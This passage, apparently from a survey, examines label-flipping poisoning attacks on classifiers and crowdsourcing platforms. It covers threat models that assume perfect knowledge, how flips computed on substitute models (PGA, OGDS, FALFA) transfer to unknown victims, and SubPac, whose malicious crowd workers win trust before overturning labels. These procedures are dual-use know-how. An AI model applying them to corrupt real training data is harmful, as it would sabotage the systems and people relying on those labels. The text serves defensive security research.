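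The FAIL model also helps to explain how ignorance hurts an attacker. Someone who doesn't know the features or the algorithm will misjudge how the victim responds to the attack. Someone with only part of the training data may exploit a gap in that data, unaware that the victim has examples there. Such an attacker will probably overestimate the damage.

The "leverage" part needs a different definition for label contamination. The attackers in Suciu and colleagues' experiments alter inputs and have no control over labels. Because a label attacker cannot alter features, leverage would have to mean the set of labels the attacker can change.

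### The case for the assumption

Xiao and colleagues (2015) say they assume perfect knowledge to analyse the largest drop in performance an SVM might suffer and judge whether label attacks are a relevant threat. They leave attackers with limited knowledge of the training data to future work. This order is sensible because if an attacker who knows everything can do little harm with a given number of flips, there is little reason to worry about one who knows less.

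Biggio and colleagues call the perfect-knowledge setting "potentially too pessimistic" but value it because it gives a lower bound on the classifier's performance under attack. NIST, like Cinà and colleagues, also considers it useful for evaluating defences. A defence that withstands every attack by someone with full knowledge will also withstand anyone who knows less and can change the same labels.

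But the experiments don't fully establish that lower bound, because doing so would require the most damaging set of flips, and the methods in the previous section only approximate it. In the 2015 example with straight-line classes, the best of ten random attempts did more harm than ALFA, so ALFA's result was not the worst case. Such an experiment shows that the victim can lose at least a certain amount of accuracy, but a better attack might do more damage. Only a certificate, which covers every possible set of flips within the budget, can rule that out.

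The assumption also draws on an old rule of cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key stays secret. Too many people know how the system works, and replacing it takes much longer than changing a key. Biggio and colleagues apply similar reasoning to classifiers. They argue that keeping the algorithm or the features secret may be impractical, and that security that depends on this secrecy can fail catastrophically when the secrets get out. For this reason, they explain, researchers often assume that the attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and the feature representation.

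That is still less than full knowledge. Kerckhoffs's principle is about the design of a system, and it isn't obvious that a training set is part of the design. The training data could be seen as the key, although they would make a poor one, because a company can't easily replace leaked data and some of the people who supply labels may be the attackers. Even so, the principle supports assuming that the attacker knows the algorithm, settings and features much more strongly than it supports assuming that the attacker knows every input and label.

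Full knowledge is mathematically convenient as well. If the attacker knows everything about training, each choice of flips z leads to one definite classifier f_z, which the attacker can find by training it. An attacker who is unsure which model the victim uses has to decide what to maximise. One possibility is the average damage over all the candidates,

maximise Σ p_v D_v(z)

where D_v(z) is the damage to candidate v and p_v is the probability that v is the real victim. The attacker must now train every candidate for every set of flips, and the best flips depend on probabilities that are hard to check. Suciu and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with weaker attackers require further design choices, which vary with the application. Full knowledge avoids most of these choices and makes it easier to compare results from different papers. This helps to explain why the assumption is so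 common, but it has no bearing on what real attackers know.

### The case against

Zhao and colleagues object that full knowledge of the victim model may be unrealistic. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) raises the same objection about an earlier stage, when a platform collects labels from its workers. Several workers usually label each item, and an aggregation model combines their answers. The simplest model takes a majority vote. Others, such as the Dawid–Skene model, estimate how reliable each worker is and give less weight to answers from unreliable workers.

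Before Chen and colleagues, researchers had designed an attack on the Dawid–Skene aggregation model in which malicious workers agree with everyone else on items whose labels they are unlikely to overturn. This makes the workers look reliable, so their false labels get more weight on other items. To plan the attack, the attacker needs to know the aggregation model's parameters, but Chen and colleagues point out that a platform's model can be a black box. For a crowd worker, the aggregation model is therefore another unknown besides the seven in the table, since the labels that workers submit may differ from the ones used in training.

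*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, which asked what outsiders could access. Of these, 71.6 per cent said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6 per cent said that the data were public. For the model, the figures were 75.5 and 7.7 per cent. Only 1.8 per cent said that outsiders had access to the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. Another 32.8 per cent let outsiders send inputs and see outputs but nothing more, and 25.1 per cent allowed no access at all. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes attackers have more access than they usually do in practice, although the conditions for all six types of attack they studied, including poisoning, do occur.

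These figures probably understate what outsiders know. The survey measured access, but a company can keep its model private and still describe the algorithm in a blog post or job advertisement. Also, among respondents whose training data outsiders could not reach, about 17 per cent took more than half of their data from public sources. An attacker could read those sources and perhaps tamper with them before the company collected the data.

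Apruzzese and colleagues looked for signs that real attackers use detailed knowledge of a model. A security company gave them records from a commercial phishing detector, which in July 2022 had marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain. They went through 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The attackers had blurred or cropped logos, changed the style of company names and used other simple tricks, none of which requires knowing how the model works. Industry participants at a research seminar that month had also said that real attackers guess.

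The phishing study is weak evidence about label contamination. It concerns evasion, where an attacker can often try a new disguise straight away, while a label attacker may have to wait for the victim to retrain before seeing any effect. Having fewer chances to experiment makes prior knowledge more valuable. The sample also contained only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page with a calculated disguise good enough to make the detector confident the page was harmless. In the slides for a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients, the derivatives that show which small changes would affect a model most. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is also about evasion, argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical against network intrusion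 detectors because real attackers cannot see a deployed model's gradients.

A stronger objection is that the model is only one component of the system an attacker faces. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four layers of defence against spam, which check whether an action is automated, whether the account is fake or stolen, whether its activity looks abnormal and, last, whether the content breaks the rules. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. A company could run similar checks on accounts that report spam and discard the suspicious reports before training. Even an attacker with a perfect copy of the classifier would then not know which false labels would reach the training data.

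### Worst cases and forecasts

Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear what a full-knowledge result is meant to show. In the 2015 experiments, flipping a carefully chosen 20 per cent of the labels raised an SVM's error to close to 50 per cent. This shows how much tampering those SVMs can withstand, and it would remain true even if no attacker ever had the necessary knowledge. Predicting that attackers will do this to deployed systems requires separate evidence about who wants to attack, what they know and what resources the attack would require.

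Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge, but reasonable for companies to deal with common threats first, because security work costs money. In their scheme, the risk of an attack depends on its likelihood and on the damage it would do. Full-knowledge experiments help estimate the damage but not the likelihood. Equally, a lack of known attacks doesn't show that a system would survive one.

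The distinction can change practical decisions, such as which kernel to use, because the safest model against a fully informed attacker may not be the safest in ordinary use. In the 2012 experiment on straight-line classes, ALFA left the RBF SVM with a higher error than the linear SVM, so someone worried about the worst case would choose the linear one. But under the careless labeller, the linear SVM made about twice as many errors as the RBF SVM. A company whose main problem is careless labelling might pick the wrong kernel if it relied on the full-knowledge result. The data sets were small and artificial, and the ranking could differ elsewhere.

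### Who could know nearly everything?

Insiders are the clearest example of attackers with full knowledge, but Grosse and colleagues' percentages cover only outsiders. The engineers who build a system can usually look up its algorithm, settings, features and training data, and they may also know how it screens labels. An insider with access to the labels closely resembles the attacker in the 2012 and 2015 papers.

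Some outsiders can learn much about a victim's model from public data. Suciu and colleagues mention systems that predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. These systems may be trained on public records that an attacker can also download, though the attacker might still have to guess which records the victim used and how it cleaned them.

The victim's settings are often easier to work out than they seem. Zhao and colleagues trained their SVMs with LIBSVM, which by default uses the RBF kernel, sets C to 1, and bases the kernel width only on the number of features. A careful victim will tune these values by cross-validation, but an attacker who has the training data can do the same and will probably arrive at similar ones.

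In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 48.1 per cent of respondents said that they took pre-trained models from third parties and fine-tuned them, meaning that they trained them further on their own data. Only 24.3 per cent used no third-party models. Many pre-trained models, including those in the Llama and Qwen families, have open weights, which anyone can download. NIST warns that relying on pre-trained models makes organisations more vulnerable to attacks on machine learning in general.

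Open weights can reveal the feature representation to a label attacker. Cinà and colleagues describe a form of fine-tuning in which the pre-trained network turns each input into a list of features and stays fixed, while the victim trains only a classifier on top of it. An attacker who finds out which public network the victim uses can compute exactly the same features. The attacker may then only have to target a small linear classifier, similar to those the early methods were developed for. If the victim retrains the whole network, the features change during training and the public weights are only a starting point. In both cases, the attacker still lacks the victim's own training examples and labels, which do not come with the public weights.

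## Does an attack computed on a substitute model work on an unknown victim?

An attacker who does not know the victim's learning algorithm can choose one, use it to train a model on the same data, and compute the label flips against that model, which is called a substitute or surrogate. Transferability is the degree to which an attack computed on the substitute also harms the victim. Cinà and colleagues distinguish these transfer attacks from query attacks, in which the attacker sends inputs to the victim and uses its outputs to improve the attack. They report that most black-box poisoning attacks have relied on substitutes.

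In 2017, Zhao and colleagues tested label contamination attacks computed on substitute models. ALFA and related attacks were designed for SVMs, so the researchers first devised projected gradient ascent (PGA), which also works on other models. They then used PGA to compute label flips on one model and measured how much those flips harmed other models.

### Turning the boundary towards a target

PGA starts from an objective model f*, which is any rule that gives each input the label the attacker would like the victim to give it. The attacker replaces this rule with the linear classifier closest to it, whose weight vector is the w* of the previous section. For an integrity attack, the inputs used to learn w* can include some that the attacker has no preference about. The attack then maximises the cosine of the angle between w and w*:

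U = w·w* / (‖w‖ ‖w*‖)

Both vectors include the constant b as an extra weight. The cosine ignores their lengths, which is reasonable because doubling all the weights does not change any predictions.

For an availability attack, the attacker learns w* from the training data with all labels reversed. If the attacker uses the substitute's own algorithm, w* equals −w₀, where w₀ is the weight vector the algorithm learns from the true labels. This holds because the losses Zhao and colleagues use depend only on the product of label and score, so reversing all the labels has the same effect as reversing all the weights. Moving the learned weights as close as possible to −w₀ means turning them as far as possible from w₀, so PGA has nearly the same objective as alfa-tilt. The best outcome under both is a complete reversal of the classifier, while ALFA tends to stop at about 50 per cent error.

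As in ALFA, each flip variable z_i can take any value from 0 to 1 during the search. The method works as follows:

1. Give each z_i a random starting value.
2. Flip the labels with the largest z_i, up to the budget B.
3. Train the substitute on these labels to get its weight vector w and the weight α_i of each example.
4. Calculate how U would respond to a small change in each z_i, and move all the z_i a short way in the direction that raises U.
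5. Cut off any values below 0 or above 1, then shrink them if necessary so that their sum is at most B. This is the "projection" in the method's name.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the values settle or after a fixed number of rounds.

The stopping test printed for step 2 can't be right. Taken literally, it adds up the same z value n times and compares the total with B. If it is read as a running total, the procedure would flip every label, because step 5 has already brought the sum of all the z_i down to B or less. The sensible interpretation is to flip the B labels with the largest z_i.

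Step 4 uses the gradient given in the previous section, which the chain rule splits into three factors:

∂U/∂z_i = Σ_j (∂U/∂w_j) · (∂w_j/∂y'_i) · (∂y'_i/∂z_i)

The last factor is −2y_i, because the contaminated label is y'_i = y_i(1 − 2z_i). The first is also exact:

∂U/∂w_j = (‖w‖² w*_j − (w·w*) w_j) / (‖w‖³ ‖w*‖)

The middle factor is the difficult one because it describes how training responds to a changed label. Zhao and colleagues set it to α_i x_ij. This would be exact if the weights α_i stayed fixed, but training recalculates all of them whenever a label changes. PGA's gradient is only approximate because it leaves out these changes, which Alfa-cr estimates.

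With an SVM, this shortcut gives a derivative of zero for any example beyond the margin, because α_i = 0, so the gradient gives PGA no basis for flipping it. Yet flipping it could raise its weight to C, which is why the 2011 heuristic normally chooses such examples first. The random start partly solves the problem by flipping some of these examples. Once they violate the margin, they have positive weights, so PGA can use the gradient to determine whether to keep them flipped.

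An availability attack needs the random start for another reason. With the true labels, w points in exactly the opposite direction to w*. The formula for ∂U/∂w_j then gives zero for every weight, so an attack that started from the true labels would never change them.

The outcome of PGA depends on its starting values, so Zhao and colleagues run it 50 times and report the best attack, but they do not say how they choose it. An attacker could pick the run that most damages the substitute, but would not know which run most damages an unknown victim.

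The same method works for SVMs with kernels, where w and w* contain weights for the richer set of features. The RBF kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with a finite number of sines and cosines of random combinations of the inputs. Label flips computed on an RBF substitute therefore depend on this additional approximation.

In their comparison of attacks on a linear SVM, PGA did more damage than both ALFA and the best of 50 random attempts. On W8a, a data set with 10,000 examples and 300 features, PGA reduced the victim's accuracy from 90 to 30 per cent by flipping 30 per cent of the labels. Its lead over ALFA may come partly from its different aim, since trying to reverse the classifier can push accuracy well below 50 per cent.

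### Five substitutes and eight victims

Zhao and colleagues found the first hint of transfer in a small test. They computed integrity attacks on five models, using 100 artificial points in two dimensions and an arbitrary target boundary. By flipping 20 labels, they could bring the models' boundaries very close to the target, and the flipped points were highly similar across models.

They then used the same five kinds of model as substitutes on real data. Three are linear: the SVM, logistic regression, which uses the loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), and the least-squares SVM, which uses (1 − y f(x))². The other two are SVMs with a polynomial and an RBF kernel. For each substitute, they computed an availability attack that flipped 30 per cent of the labels, and trained eight victims on the altered data. Five victims were the same kinds of model as the substitutes. The others were a decision tree,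 which applies a series of simple tests to the features, a nearest-neighbour classifier, and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class.

Zhao and colleagues report these accuracies for Skin, a data set with 5,000 examples and three features. Each row is a victim model, and each column is the substitute model on which they computed the label flips. Lower accuracy means a more damaging attack.

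| Victim | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | Least-squares SVM | Polynomial SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Least-squares SVM | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Polynomial SVM | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| RBF SVM | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Decision tree | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
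| Nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

The attack computed on the RBF SVM reduced the accuracy of an RBF victim to 0.38 but left a linear SVM at 0.94. Attacks computed on the three linear models worked much better on other models. Zhao and colleagues conclude that linear models are better substitutes than nonlinear ones, and their results on two other data sets, Australian (690 examples) and Spambase (4,601 examples), support this. Over all three data sets, label flips computed on one linear model left the other linear models with an average accuracy of 0.52 and the polynomial and RBF SVMs with 0.60. Flips computed on the polynomial and RBF SVMs left the linear models with 0.77.

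Attacks computed on nonlinear substitutes did not work much better against other nonlinear models. On Spambase, for instance, the RBF attack left the polynomial SVM at 0.84. An attacker who correctly guesses that the victim is nonlinear would therefore gain little by choosing a nonlinear substitute, unless they also guess the right kernel.

### What an accuracy of 0.70 means

The nearest-neighbour victim scored between 0.69 and 0.71 in 14 of the 15 combinations of data set and substitute. These scores are probably very weak evidence about transfer, even though they look like moderate damage from every attack.

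The reason is that Zhao and colleagues appear to measure accuracy on the training inputs with their original labels. They define the test set for an availability attack as those inputs with the labels reversed, but a successful attack would produce high accuracy on that set, and they report low accuracy for successful attacks. Their earlier comparison with ALFA also measures accuracy on the training set.

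A victim that memorises its training labels will repeat every false one and get all the rest right. If the attacker flips 30 per cent of the labels, this victim scores 0.70 whichever ones the attacker chooses. The experiments used MATLAB, whose nearest-neighbour classifier looks at only one neighbour by default, and the nearest neighbour of a training example is the example itself. In the six-point example, too, any three flips caused three errors. The one exception, 0.75 on Skin, could come from identical inputs with different labels, which are likely in a data set with only three features. This explanation is an inference from the set-up, but it fits the scores better than the idea that the attack transfers equally well from every substitute.

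The decision tree's scores have a similar problem. They range from 0.62 to 0.76, with 12 of the 15 between 0.66 and 0.71. A tree with enough branches can also memorise most of its training labels. On new inputs, both victims might do better or worse than these scores suggest, depending on where the false labels are.

The other victims' scores are more informative because a linear model with a few dozen weights cannot memorise thousands of labels. When its accuracy falls well below 0.70, it must be misclassifying many examples whose labels the attacker never changed. The results for naive Bayes are some of the best evidence that attacks transfer between different kinds of model. Naive Bayes was never used as a substitute, yet label flips computed on the linear models reduced its accuracy to between 0.33 and 0.56.

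An accuracy above 0.70 means that the victim resisted some of the false labels. On Spambase, the polynomial SVM scored 0.76 under the attack computed on the polynomial SVM itself. PGA therefore did little harm even when the substitute and victim were the same, so we can conclude little about transferability from the weak transfer of these flips to other models, which scored between 0.61 and 0.74. All three linear substitutes did more damage to the polynomial SVM, reducing its accuracy to 0.62 or 0.63.

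For 7 of the 15 combinations of data set and victim where the victim was also one of the substitutes, an attack computed on a different model did more damage than the one computed on the victim's own model. Some of these differences are only 0.01 or 0.02, but on Skin the linear SVM scored 0.56 under the attack computed on a linear SVM and 0.46 under the one computed on the least-squares SVM. An attacker who knew the victim could have tried both attacks and used the more damaging one. PGA's full-knowledge results are therefore not worst cases, and comparing them with its transfer results understates the value of knowing the victim.

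The attacker in these experiments has all the training data and features, and only doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm. The results show that attacks can often succeed under these conditions, but they don't show what happens when the attacker also lacks the data.

### Why flips transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer an explanation based on gradients. They begin with evasion, where the attacker changes an input by a small amount of size ε. An attacker with a substitute moves the input in the direction that raises the substitute's loss fastest. The victim's loss then rises by approximately

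ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the victim's loss and θ is the angle between this gradient and the substitute's. If the two gradients point the same way, the attack is as good as one computed on the victim. At 60 degrees it has half the effect, and at 90 degrees it has none. The formula contains two of their three factors: the alignment of the gradients, cos θ, and the victim's own vulnerability, ‖∇ℓ‖. A victim with a small gradient is hard to harm whatever substitute the attacker uses.

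Their third factor is how much the substitute's loss varies when it trains on different samples of the same kind of data. This depends on the substitute's complexity, meaning its capacity to fit details of the training set. A complex substitute may have weak points that come only from its particular sample, and an attack that exploits them may fail against the victim.

The same reasoning works for poisoning if the attacker measures the victim's loss on clean validation data after training. But Demontis and colleagues' poisoning attacks insert new examples with adjusted inputs, whereas a label attacker can only choose which existing labels to flip. To a first approximation, this attacker flips the labels that would do the most damage to the substitute, and the attack transfers if flipping the same labels also does a lot of damage to the victim. Suppose an attacker can flip one of three labels,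 which would raise the substitute's loss by 5, 4 and 1 and the victim's by 1, 4 and 5. The attacker will flip the first label and do a fifth of the possible damage to the victim. The approximation is rough because a flip is a large change and alters the effects of other flips.

Alignment helps to explain the results on Skin. The three linear models all have a boundary of the form w·x + b = 0 and differ only in their loss, so mostly the same false labels should turn the boundary in each. An RBF SVM can bend its boundary around a group of false labels in one region, but a linear SVM can't, so groups that pull its boundary in different directions may cancel out. Flips that turn a linear boundary, by contrast, have to push it in a consistent direction across the whole data set. In a two-dimensional test, Zhao and colleagues observed that the flipped points formed two clusters and were mostly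 extreme points. Many kinds of model could learn such a simple pattern.

Demontis and colleagues tested transfer between models with strong and weak regularisation. In their main poisoning experiment, the victims learned to tell handwritten eights from nines using 500 training examples, to which the attacker added up to 125 more. Weakly regularised victims were more vulnerable than strongly regularised victims of the same type. An inserted example influences an SVM in proportion to its weight α, which tends to be larger when regularisation is weak. The same should apply to flipped labels, since α_i also appears in PGA's gradient and cannot exceed C.

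Simple, strongly regularised models were the best substitutes for evasion attacks. For poisoning, the best substitutes usually had about the same level of regularisation as the victim, because alignment mattered more than the stability of the substitute's loss. Simple logistic and ridge models (ridge is a form of regularised least squares) were an exception, as attacks computed on them generally transferred better to linear victims. In a second experiment, on face photographs, simple and complex substitutes did not differ significantly, which Demontis and colleagues attribute to the smaller training sets.

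Demontis and colleagues' advice to match the victim's regularisation is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' preference for linear substitutes, because the two studies make different comparisons. Demontis and colleagues warn that complexity can be compared only between models trained with the same algorithm, while Zhao and colleagues compare different algorithms and kernels. An attacker could start with a linear model and then try to estimate how strongly the victim is regularised, though this requires more information about the victim, such as default settings.

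Demontis and colleagues also found that some attacks computed on a substitute did more damage than attacks computed on the victim. They suggest that a smoother substitute makes the search for an attack less likely to get stuck at a poor solution. This could explain some of the similar cases in Zhao and colleagues' results, although PGA's approximate gradient could also be the cause.

### Were Zhao and colleagues the first?

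Zhao and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to study the transferability of poisoning attacks. Researchers had already been using substitute models for evasion attacks since 2013, and by 2016 others had tested how well evasion attacks transferred among five kinds of classifier. The 2017 experiment by Zhao and colleagues has a similar design.

Demontis and colleagues do not cite the 2017 paper. They call their study the first in-depth one on the transferability of poisoning attacks against availability. They mention only a preliminary investigation, another 2017 study, which found that poisoning examples transferred among very simple networks. Zhao and colleagues' claim is therefore reasonable if it refers to systematic tests of poisoning across learning algorithms, but they did not invent the substitute attack.

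### Choosing candidates with decision trees

PGA considers every label in the training set, which is slow when the set is large. Vasu, Seetharaman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers*, first narrow down the choice. The attacker trains LightGBM, which adds together many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones, and calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction for every training example. A small gradient means the model already predicts the label well. The attacker keeps a large share of these easy examples, adds a random selection of the others, and considers flipping only the labels in this group, which usually contains at most 50 to 70 per cent of the training set.

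The main version of their attack, OGDS, then proceeds much like ALFA. It compares each candidate's loss under the original substitute and under the contaminated one, chooses the most valuable flips by linear programming, and retrains. After several rounds, the attacker keeps the set of flips that caused the highest error on validation data. When all flips count equally toward the attacker's limit, sorting the candidates selects the same flips as linear programming, so a faster version, sGDS, sorts them instead. In their timings, each round took 21 seconds with sGDS, 25 with OGDS and 193 with PGA.

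Vasu and colleagues compared sGDS with PGA using logistic regression as both substitute and victim. sGDS caused a higher error in 16 of 18 comparisons across six data sets and tied in one. However, PGA caused less error in their tests than in the original study by Zhao and colleagues. With 30 per cent of the labels flipped, Vasu and colleagues report PGA errors of 31 per cent on Australian and 38 per cent on Spambase, while Zhao and colleagues' accuracies correspond to errors of 47 and 52 per cent. Zhao and colleagues kept the best of 50 runs, which may explain part of the gap. Their Spambase error is also higher than the 46 per cent that Vasu and colleagues obtained with sGDS, so the advantage of sGDS is less clear than the direct comparison suggests.

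Vasu and colleagues also tested transfer among five models on five data sets, again with 30 per cent of the labels flipped. They observe that the error depended much more on the victim than on the substitute, and conclude that their attack transfers well. But victims that memorised the false labels would produce the same pattern. LightGBM's error as a victim was between 28 and 32 per cent in 23 of 25 cases, close to the share of false labels. On Wine, which has 130 examples, every error rate they report is a multiple of 1/130, allowing for rounding. This suggests that they measured errors on the whole data set, including the examples used for training. If so, LightGBM may have repeated the false labels it was trained on.

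Other results from this test agree with the 2017 findings. Logistic regression was often a good substitute. On Spambase, label flips computed on it raised the error of naive Bayes to 62.5 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent for flips computed on naive Bayes itself. On Skin, the attack computed on an SVM left logistic regression with an error of 7.6 per cent, slightly below the 8.3 per cent it had with clean labels. Vasu and colleagues do not name the SVM's kernel, but scikit-learn, the software they used, uses the RBF kernel by default. If they kept this default, their result closely matches Zhao and colleagues' failed attack on a linear SVM, which used an RBF SVM as the substitute.

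They ran a further test on EMBER, a data set for detecting malicious software, with 12,000 examples and 2,351 features. This time they flipped only 10 per cent of the labels and measured errors on validation data, so a victim could not reach a high error just by memorising. These are the error rates in per cent:

| Attack and substitute | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | LightGBM | Naive Bayes |
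|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 41.1 | 18.5 | 2.2 | 47.2 |
| PGA, logistic regression | 47.7 | 19.0 | 7.8 | 48.8 |
| OGDS, logistic regression | 49.9 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 47.9 |
| OGDS, nearest neighbours | 41.8 | 24.5 | 4.6 | 47.7 |
| OGDS, LightGBM | 48.2 | 18.7 | 5.3 | 46.1 |
| OGDS, naive Bayes | 45.4 | 19.8 | 4.4 | 48.8 |

OGDS with logistic regression as the substitute raised LightGBM's error from 2.2 to 29 per cent, while the attack computed on LightGBM itself raised it to only 5.3 per cent. Logistic regression misclassifies 41.1 per cent of the examples in this task without any attack, so a substitute evidently doesn't have to be accurate to produce damaging flips.

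This is a single result on one data set, and LightGBM was not a completely unknown victim. OGDS always uses LightGBM to select its candidates, whatever the substitute, so the attacker had already trained a model of the victim's type. That can't fully explain the attack's success, because the attacks computed on nearest neighbours and naive Bayes used the same selection method and did little damage. PGA also used logistic regression but reached only 7.8 per cent. The combination of candidates and substitute seems to matter, but Vasu and colleagues do not test why. The attack also chooses its best round by the error on validation data, so if the reported error was measured on the same data, it will be somewhat too high.

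### Neural networks on tabular data

Vasu and colleagues left deep networks to future work. In *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023) apply a similar method to small neural networks, but their attacker knows the architecture. Their attack, FALFA, targets models that output a probability p for the positive class and train on labels of 0 or 1 with cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalises confident wrong answers.

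Like ALFA, FALFA looks for labels that the contaminated model fits well and the original model fits badly. With cross-entropy, the difference between the two losses is linear in the contaminated labels, apart from a part that doesn't depend on them. The attacker therefore minimises

Σ (a_i − b_i) y'_i

where b_i = log((1 − p_i)/p_i) comes from the original network and a_i is the same expression for the contaminated one. If the original network gives an example a probability of 0.1 and the contaminated network gives it 0.9, then b_i is about 2.2 and a_i about −2.2. The label 1 contributes −4.4 to the sum and the label 0 contributes nothing, so FALFA favours 1. It starts with random flips, trains the contaminated network, chooses new labels by linear programming within the budget, and repeats until the labels settle. ALFA includes two copies of every example in its linear program, while FALFA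 needs only one.

Chang and colleagues tested FALFA on ten tabular data sets, using networks with two hidden layers of 128 units and measuring accuracy on separate test data. Flipping 10 per cent of the labels at random lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on average. FALFA lowered it by between 2.3 and 11.6 points, depending on the data set. ALFA, which they computed on an RBF SVM, did about as well overall but was slower, taking 406 seconds on the slowest data set compared with 22 for FALFA.

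They also found that these attacks can be hard to notice from the training results alone. Random flips lowered the network's accuracy on both its training labels and clean test data. Under FALFA and ALFA, test accuracy fell while training accuracy stayed high, because the attacks choose false labels that the contaminated model can fit.

Chang and colleagues do not test whether FALFA's label flips transfer to other architectures. They show that an attacker who knows the architecture can harm a small network much more with chosen flips than with random ones, but not how much of the damage depends on knowing the architecture.

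### Missing training data

A substitute can replace an unknown algorithm more easily than it can replace unknown training data. In Demontis and colleagues' threat model, a black-box attacker knows the features but not the classifier or its training set, and collects similar data to train a substitute. In their evasion experiments on handwritten digits, the substitutes and the victim trained on different examples. Attacks still transferred about equally well when the substitutes had only a fifth as many examples as the victim.

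This is encouraging for an attacker who disguises inputs, or who inserts new examples that could be useful in many training sets. A label attacker has a harder problem, because each flip changes the label of a particular example in the victim's data. Similar data might reveal what kind of example to mislabel, such as very obvious spam, but the attacker would still have to find such examples among those whose labels they can change. The effect of the flips would also depend on labels the attacker cannot see.

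## Can an attacker corrupt the source of the labels without knowing the model?

An attacker can corrupt labels at their source without knowing anything about the classifier. He needs some influence over the source, which might be a crowdsourcing platform, the users of a mail service or a set of antivirus programs, and some idea of how it behaves. For example, a spammer who clicks "not spam" on his own messages supplies both the examples and their labels, so he doesn't have to search the victim's training set for a useful example.

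### How a platform merges its workers' answers

Before any classifier sees a crowd worker's answer, the platform merges it with other workers' answers to the same item, so a malicious worker has to get past the merging rule first. Chen and colleagues show that the common rules share one form. Every answer adds some weight to each possible label, and the label with the largest total wins. The rules differ in how they set the weights:

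- Majority voting counts all answers equally.
- Weighted majority voting gives each worker a single weight, which is larger for better workers.
- ZenCrowd estimates the probability p that a worker answers correctly and derives the weight from it.
- The Dawid–Skene model estimates separate error rates for each true class, and also takes into account how common each class is.

With two possible labels, ZenCrowd gives each answer a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the worker is right. A worker who is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.4, so the first outvotes five of the second. A worker who guesses at random is right 50 per cent of the time and has a weight of zero. Below 50 per cent the weight is negative, and the worker's answers count as evidence for the opposite label.

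The platform does not know p in advance, so it starts from provisional labels, estimates how often each worker agrees with them, recomputes the labels using those estimates, and repeats. This procedure handles crude attackers well. An attacker who always answers wrongly disagrees with nearly everyone and soon loses influence, or even helps the platform.

### Choosing the items as well as the answers

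The earlier attack on Dawid–Skene, in which malicious workers earn trust by agreeing with the majority on most items, assumed that the platform decides which items each worker labels. Chen and colleagues point out that workers can often choose for themselves. Their attack, SubPac, therefore picks both the items and the answers. It minimises

−(change in the merged labels) + λ · (disagreement between the malicious answers and the original merged labels)

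where the constant λ sets how much the attacker cares about looking honest. The budget is the total number of answers that the malicious workers give.

The two terms conflict, because an attacker cannot overturn a label without disagreeing with it. The attacker can ease this conflict by dissenting only on items that divide the honest workers and siding with the majority on the rest. Suppose that ten honest workers label each item and the platform takes a majority vote. Five malicious workers cannot change the label if the honest workers all agree, but three can if the honest workers split six to four.

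This is another bilevel problem, since the platform fits its merging rule after the attacker has answered. Much like the attacks on classifiers, SubPac replaces each yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1, fits a merging rule to all the answers, shifts these numbers in the direction that improves the objective, and repeats. A penalty keeps the total within the budget. If the attacker doesn't know the platform's rule, SubPac uses a substitute.

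Chen and colleagues tested the attack on four sets of real answers:

| Data set | Question for the workers | Items | Honest workers | Honest answers per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temp | In what order did two events happen? | 462 | 76 | 10 |
| rte | Does one sentence follow from another? | 800 | 164 | 10 |
| sentiment | Is a review of a company favourable? | 1,000 | 85 | 20 |
| ER | Do two descriptions refer to the same product? | 8,315 | 176 | 3 |

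The success rate is the share of correctly merged labels that the attack makes wrong. In the first test, the platform used Dawid–Skene. Five malicious workers took part on each of the first three data sets and one on ER, each labelling up to about 40 per cent of the items. SubPac overturned more labels than the earlier attack, and more than workers who answered at random or always wrongly, but its success rates stayed in single figures on three of the four data sets.

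Platforms also check workers with "gold" questions, whose answers they already know. Chen and colleagues write that SubPac's malicious workers scored higher on these than honest workers on average. Their figures support this for only two data sets, sentiment, where the malicious workers scored 87 per cent and the honest ones 80, and ER, where they scored 91 and 79. On Temp and rte, the malicious workers scored about 75 per cent and the honest ones 84. A score of 75 per cent is still respectable, and a platform that dismissed everyone below it would probably lose many honest workers too.

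### Which substitute rule to attack

To find out how well the attack transfers, Chen and colleagues computed it on four substitute rules and tested each version on eight rules that a platform might use. The table gives each version's average success rate over the eight victims in per cent, with the lowest rate in brackets. Both figures come from the individual results in their paper.

| Substitute | Temp | rte | sentiment | ER |
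|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 45 (0) | 39 (0) | 2 (0) | 57 (2) |
| Weighted majority voting | 21 (0) | 34 (0) | 13 (0) | 55 (1) |
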